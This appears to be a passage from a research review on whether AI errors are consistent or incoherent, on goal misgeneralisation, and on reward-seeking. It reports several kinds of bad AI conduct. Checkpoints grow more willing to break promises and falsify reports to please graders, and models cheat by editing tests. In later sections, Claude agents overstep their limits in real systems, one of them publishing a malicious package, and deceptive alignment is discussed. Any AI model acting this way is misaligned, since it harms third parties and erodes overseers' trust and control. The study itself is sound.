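To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than that question's median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

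Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, but the questions themselves still could if, as one critic suggested, long arguments can justify more answers than short ones. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model picks it 60% of the time in both halves.

| Attempts | Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
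| Longer reasoning | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

If the model made just as many mistakes in the longer attempts but spread them over more options, the correlation would still help predict what errors look like, but it would be weaker evidence that models lose track of what they are doing.

Equal average accuracy could also hide a change in how consistent a model's errors are. In short attempts, a model might always get the same three of five questions right and always miss the other two in the same way. In long attempts, it might get each of the five right 60% of the time. Its accuracy would be 60% in both cases, but its errors would go from perfectly consistent to quite inconsistent.

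### Reasoning budgets and averaging

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts.

Length alone therefore doesn't seem to make errors inconsistent. A more likely explanation is that the model has often run into trouble when an attempt is unusually long. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. On GPQA the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU the models that wrote it more often on a question tended to have *less* consistent errors.

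Averaging works better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.38 and a variance of 0.62, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.155 and error-incoherence from 0.62 to 0.29. With 32 answers, the variance is about 0.02 and error-incoherence about 0.05.

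Inconsistent errors are relatively easy to fix when someone can ask a model the same question again and average its answers, but averaging doesn't fix consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help in a similar way. However, an agent that has deleted a database can't undo the deletion by averaging over 31 other attempts.

### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones. As models grew, error-incoherence therefore fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Reasoning length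 predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The fall on easy questions may simply reflect mistakes in the answer key. The calculation assumes that every answer in the key is right. If a few are wrong, a better model will disagree with the key on those questions every time. These disagreements will make up a growing share of its remaining "errors", so its errors will look more consistent even though its answers have improved.

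The researchers repeated the analysis with two older model families, Gemma3 and Llama3, which reason at length only when the prompt asks them to. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise in all three families. The exact pattern for Gemma3 and Llama3 depends partly on the measure of error, because the researchers' program couldn't read some of these models' answers and counted them as giving every option equal probability.

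RobertM considers the paper's abstract selective because it emphasises that larger models are less consistent "in several settings". He argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. Gemma3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions, and the apparent increases in inconsistency for Qwen3 look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings show a clear rise in inconsistency. He concludes that the relation with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent. He considers the relation between consistency and task length extremely robust.

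The survey of researchers' opinions and the small transformers trained to copy an optimiser both show a clear rise, but results are mixed in the only setting that measures language models. RobertM has the stronger argument on this point, and the revised summary of the research describes the relationship as inconsistent. The mixed results are still evidence against the simple expectation that errors become more consistent as models grow.

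### What a benchmark answer says about an objective

A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably does so because it has a false belief or lacks a skill, not because it has the wrong objective. The GPQA and MMLU results therefore mainly concern competence. Johnston argued that a competent model with the wrong objective should fail consistently, but such a model has little reason to do anything except answer a chemistry question correctly.

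SWE-bench is closer to work in which a wrong objective could matter, since the agent chooses a series of actions. However, the target is to pass the unit tests. An agent that passed them with a trick, without fixing the software, would have no measured error even though it had not done what the user wanted.

The safety questions are the most closely related to objectives, and a model that always chose the option labelled as unsafe would have a high bias. But they record what a model writes about itself in a quiz, which may differ from what it does. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected suggest that it had no settled answer to that question, at least in that format, but they don't show what it would do if someone tried to disconnect it.

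Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single measure of how much attempts differ combines at least three mechanisms, each with its own cause and remedy. The measure can't distinguish a model that loses its objective from one that retains it but miscalculates.

### Small gains per step

The length of the tasks agents can complete has grown very quickly, which may seem surprising if their errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) explains how small improvements can produce such growth.

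Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. The probability of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The task length at which the model succeeds with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Probability of completing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | about 69 |
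| 0.999 | 90% | about 690 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | about 6,900 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would increase the length of task a model can manage tenfold.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones.

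Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so the simple formula was too optimistic. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. The more mistakes this history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models were less affected by a long history, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*, and suggest it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

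Self-conditioning could make long attempts differ, because a chance slip early in one attempt leads to more slips while another attempt stays on course. However, earlier mistakes no longer affected the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before each answer. Hägele and colleagues found that these same models' errors became less consistent as their reasoning got longer, so self-conditioning from one turn to the next can't be the whole explanation.

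Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If mistakes were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,800 steps.

The prompt in this task supplies the objective, the plan and all the facts, so any remaining errors come from a lack of competence. The task shows how fast competence can improve when the objective is clear, but not whether a model that had to learn its objective in training would learn it before the competence to pursue it.

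### The length of tasks that agents complete

The best-known measure of long-task reliability is the *time horizon* used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long human experts take to complete each of a set of software tasks, then fits a curve relating that time to an agent's success rate (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

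GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

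METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

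Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' data. Progress is weaker on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot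 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Even so, the growth is large. Another commenter on RobertM's post asks how anyone could think agents are becoming less coherent when the whole industry is racing to extend this horizon. A longer horizon doesn't show whether the remaining failures resemble each other, so Sohl-Dickstein's distinction between the amount of error and its type applies here too. Developers also keep giving better agents harder tasks.

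### How much newer agents vary

METR's data suggest that a model with a 50% success rate can still get the same result every time on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet, which attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. The 63 tasks it never passed account for 315 of its 351 failures. If we count only passes and failures, its error-incoherence is at most about 0.04, so nearly all of its error looks consistent.

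The results were very different for the mid-range model GLM-5.1. In *AgentLens* (2026), it attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. If it passed those 16 half the time, its error-incoherence would be about 0.44.

The difference probably comes from how hard the tasks were for each model and has little to do with the models' aims. Most of the 87 tasks were too hard for Sonnet, while GLM-5.1 could do almost all of its tasks at least sometimes. A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures alike, even if an agent fails in a different way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an agent gets the same outcome and whether it takes a similar path to it. Without the second measurement, we can't tell whether an agent that always fails a task has a fixed wrong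 aim, lacks a skill or made five unrelated mistakes.

Newer and stronger agents still vary considerably between attempts at the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and every time on 15. Within a task, Astra's scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable 5.1 had the most stable score on the benchmark as a whole, because its variations on different tasks cancelled out, so a stable benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent behaves consistently.

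Consistency also depends on the kind of work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar from run to run. On one problem, progress depended on finding a less obvious way to state the training objective, and the agent found it in only two of four runs. The agent had the same aim in all four runs, and the results varied because it didn't always have this idea.

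### Goal drift

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. For example, an agent whose job is to check answers may reject ones that are already good enough. Such drift can be consistent, so it may not show up as variance.

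*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests for drift in a simulated stock market. The agent has instructions to maximise profit but faces pressure from news and messages to reduce emissions instead. Drift scores range from 0 to 1 and, if the agent has invested all its money, equal the share in the wrong stocks. An agent with 70% of its money in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones scores 0.3.

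The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift. Each newer model then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and most models varied a lot between runs. Inheriting drift in this way resembles self-conditioning, except that the model picks up a goal from the history as well as mistakes.

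In another test, researchers told agents to minimise emissions first and switch to profit later. After the switch, many agents put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they already held. They seem to have had the right objective but pursued it incompetently, although unclear instructions can produce similar behaviour. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini struggled until the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held, after which it followed the goal consistently.

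The clearest cases of a consistent wrong goal came when Menon and colleagues changed the instructions halfway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions, without announcing it. Agents almost always pursued one goal or the other fully. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The agents that kept to the old goal may have failed to notice the new instructions, which would be a lack of competence, or noticed and disregarded them, which would be a wrong objective. The researchers can't tell which, because both produce the same consistent error.

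## Tests of which objective trained agents pursue

Menon and colleagues couldn't tell a wrong objective from a lack of competence, but researchers who control an agent's training can distinguish them better. They can train the agent in a setting where two objectives earn exactly the same reward, then move it to one where the objectives conflict and see which it follows.

### The coin and the end of the level

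Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The game generated its levels at random, so the agent had to learn to handle obstacles rather than memorise a route. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Repeating the training from different random starting points gave the same result.

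Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new situation because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. At least two conditions are necessary. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, since otherwise it will not act capably there. There must also be a *proxy*, another objective that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues think most real problems meet both conditions.

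As in the maze with red doors, the training reward did not distinguish the two objectives, because reaching the coin and running right both scored 10 in every level. The outcome depended on which objective was easier to learn, and an agent can run right without recognising a coin.

Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimiser. Only one target fitted the data, so the transformers could hardly have become competent at pursuing another. The CoinRun agent, however, did become competent at pursuing a different target from the intended one.

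When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests, and placing it at random more often helped further. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in half of the levels where it has moved. Moving the coin in 2% of levels would then lower that agent's average reward only from 10 to 9.9. A difference of about that size in training is evidently enough to change how agents behave.

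Varying the coin's position over only part of the level can be enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. So there is no general rule for how much variation is enough.

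An agent may also be able to learn from new levels without any reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels and then kept learning, without any reward information, in levels where the coin had been moved. It reportedly generalised to pursuing the coin. Seeing the coin away from the wall may therefore help an agent separate the two objectives, if its learning method uses those observations.

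### Which proxy an agent learns

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues produced several kinds of wrong objective.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
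| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the third experiment, the agent generalised by colour instead of shape. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because nothing in training determined whether the line's colour or its shape mattered.

In the fourth, the agent came to treat collecting keys, a useful step towards opening chests, as something like a goal. Each chest takes one key, so when keys are scarce the agent should pick up every one. When there were more keys than chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them, though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. That looks more like confusion than skill, so even this standard example of competent misgeneralisation includes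 some incompetent behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made a more systematic study of which proxy an agent learns. They trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. This fits the idea that an agent learns the most noticeable objective consistent with its reward, which may not be the one its designers intended.

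The CoinRun agent's objective is harder to identify when its two components are examined separately. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* predicts future reward and guides the actor's learning. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the critic rated positions beside the end wall highest, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. If the actor had also favoured the wall, it would have stopped there or turned back, but it kept running right in all 114 cases. A researcher who took the critic's ratings for the agent's objective would therefore have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

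These results are a clear example of competence generalising further than the right objective. They are weaker evidence about which develops first, because the researchers tested agents only after training. An agent that trains with the coin moved in 2% of levels might well learn to run right first, since that earns almost full reward, and only later learn to look for the coin. Testing checkpoints from training could confirm this. Langosco and colleagues also make clear that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent could run right without comparing plans.

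### Following an objective through a training run

For a language model, the grader's approval plays the role of the end of the level. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their experiment on OpenAI's o3 shows how this dependence changed during training.

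If a prompt tells a capable model that its grader and its users want different things, the model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them instead, using invented documents such as style guides and transcripts of company meetings. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never how an AI behaves, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them.

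Changing beliefs about one authority wasn't enough. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. To avoid this, each set of documents describes two authorities with opposite preferences. For example, one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the researchers calculate

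gap = logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit stops the measure from levelling off when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

The researchers tested three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They also tested each combination with the preferences reversed, so they fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was large on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, including realistic programming exercises.

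Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also ran the honesty test described at the start, in which a model can finish its task only by breaking a promise. On the same scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint (40% against 24%) to 4.2 at the late one (87% against 9%). A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

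Both checkpoints often broke the promise before they read any documents. The early one broke it well over 40% of the time, so it could already finish the task dishonestly. Training changed how much this behaviour depended on the grader, and counting broken promises in the original checkpoints would not have revealed this change.

In this run, a model that was already fairly capable seems to have acquired a more definite objective as training continued, though not the one its developers intended. The early checkpoint did not have the right objective, since it already leaned slightly towards the grader. But its beliefs about what each authority wanted had little effect on what it did, so it was not firmly committed to a wrong objective either. Neither side of the debate quite expected this order. Arguments that competence comes first usually assume that the wrong objective is already in place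 and survives while the model's abilities grow.

Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at remembering the documents. The steady gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model that has no preference between satisfying users and complying with EU law will show no gap, however well it remembers what each calls for. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages are not estimates of how a released model would behave.

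The method has passed some checks. The researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the gaps mostly matched the authority each copy was trained to please. However, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a difference in models that had learned, in training by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

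Højmark and colleagues' evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from only one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied their method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find an increase. Olmo's training may not have made it more reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the method needs more adjustment.

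### Why variety may not be a cure

Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agent learn to pursue the coin because the coin and the end of the level were sometimes in different places. More varied tasks may not prevent reward-seeking, because a grader scores every task developers add, so "do what the grader rewards" fits all of them by definition.

More varied reinforcement learning may even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, proposes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

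Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over its training environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 attempts of practice if there are 10 environments, but only two if there are 500. A strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, can benefit from all 1,000 attempts in both cases. In the post's model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety makes it dominate by the end of training. The variety needed follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold fall in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

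This argument holds only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. If a model learns to think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, it has to learn the habit separately for each kind of task, and the advantage shrinks. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context for similar reasons, and claim only to have measured it on the tasks they used.

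Training across varied environments doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns to seek reward or to do what the developers intend, because both strategies work across environments. A reward-seeker scores better on tasks where the grader mistakenly rewards something the developers didn't want. Fixing the graders would remove this advantage, but adding more tasks of the same quality wouldn't.

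Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well. It adds that techniques such as inoculation prompting can help well-aligned motivations fit almost as well. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so a model that takes it is still following instructions.

Most arguments about how training pressures shape a model's traits are still qualitative. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make traits more or less common, and test it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to compare and test these arguments.

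### Agents that pursued a task too far

Outside such experiments, nobody has set up a situation in which two objectives lead to different behaviour, so researchers have to infer a model's objective from a failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) does this for four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machines. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

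These failures look systematic rather than incoherent. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. The models kept trying to complete the task when they should have stopped, which Anthropic calls recklessness. They also tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In one case, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake, confusing a real company with the fictional one, which had a nearly identical name.

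One innocent explanation is that the models had the right objective but a false belief. Anthropic favoured a similar explanation in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), because the models often wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

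The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but mostly didn't do so during the run.

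Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

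Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. In reruns, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading pages or data, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Its failure depended much more on the mistaken belief that it had permission, which it had never checked.

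Although the failures had a consistent direction, the models did not always take the same step. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. Such variation affects error-incoherence, the measure that Hägele and colleagues use. If we score only whether a harmful step occurs, a step that a model takes in 45% of reruns has an error-incoherence of 0.55. More than half of the error then counts as inconsistent, even if every harmful step serves the same task.

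The models' persistence also depended on their situation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Its own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue, much as earlier mistakes led to further mistakes in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues. When the research model could give up without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, but another configuration error prevented it.

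These cases can't show how often agents fail single-mindedly rather than erratically, because Anthropic found them by searching a huge number of transcripts for serious incidents. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to break into anything, so the search will mostly miss it.

The results also provide little support for the idea that such failures must increase as models improve. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may have done better partly because they recognised that the test was a simulation. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in its reinforcement-learning runs, but it did not become more common during training, and more alignment training reduced it.

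### What behaviour leaves open

Each of these experiments can rule out a particular explanation. Letting the CoinRun agent through the wall, for example, ruled out reaching the wall as its objective, but only because the researchers had thought of that possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour can identify an agent's objective without assumptions about how the agent plans.

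Langosco and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly for an agent on a small grid. They compare how probable its path would be if it were trying to reach some square with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary set of rules with no goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The method therefore distinguishes a wrong objective from a lack of competence, but it works here because the only possible objectives are the squares of the grid. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments.

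Behaviour also can't show why a model seeks reward. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another seeks it only to avoid modification and protect a different objective, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish them, because both do what they believe the grader rewards while it is watching. The two models may behave very differently once nobody can correct them.

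Evidence from inside a model can partly help to identify its objective. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments where cheating is easy and those where it is hard. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that the model uses information about the grader, as the Sokoban agent uses its plans, but it could do so without having the grader's approval as its objective.
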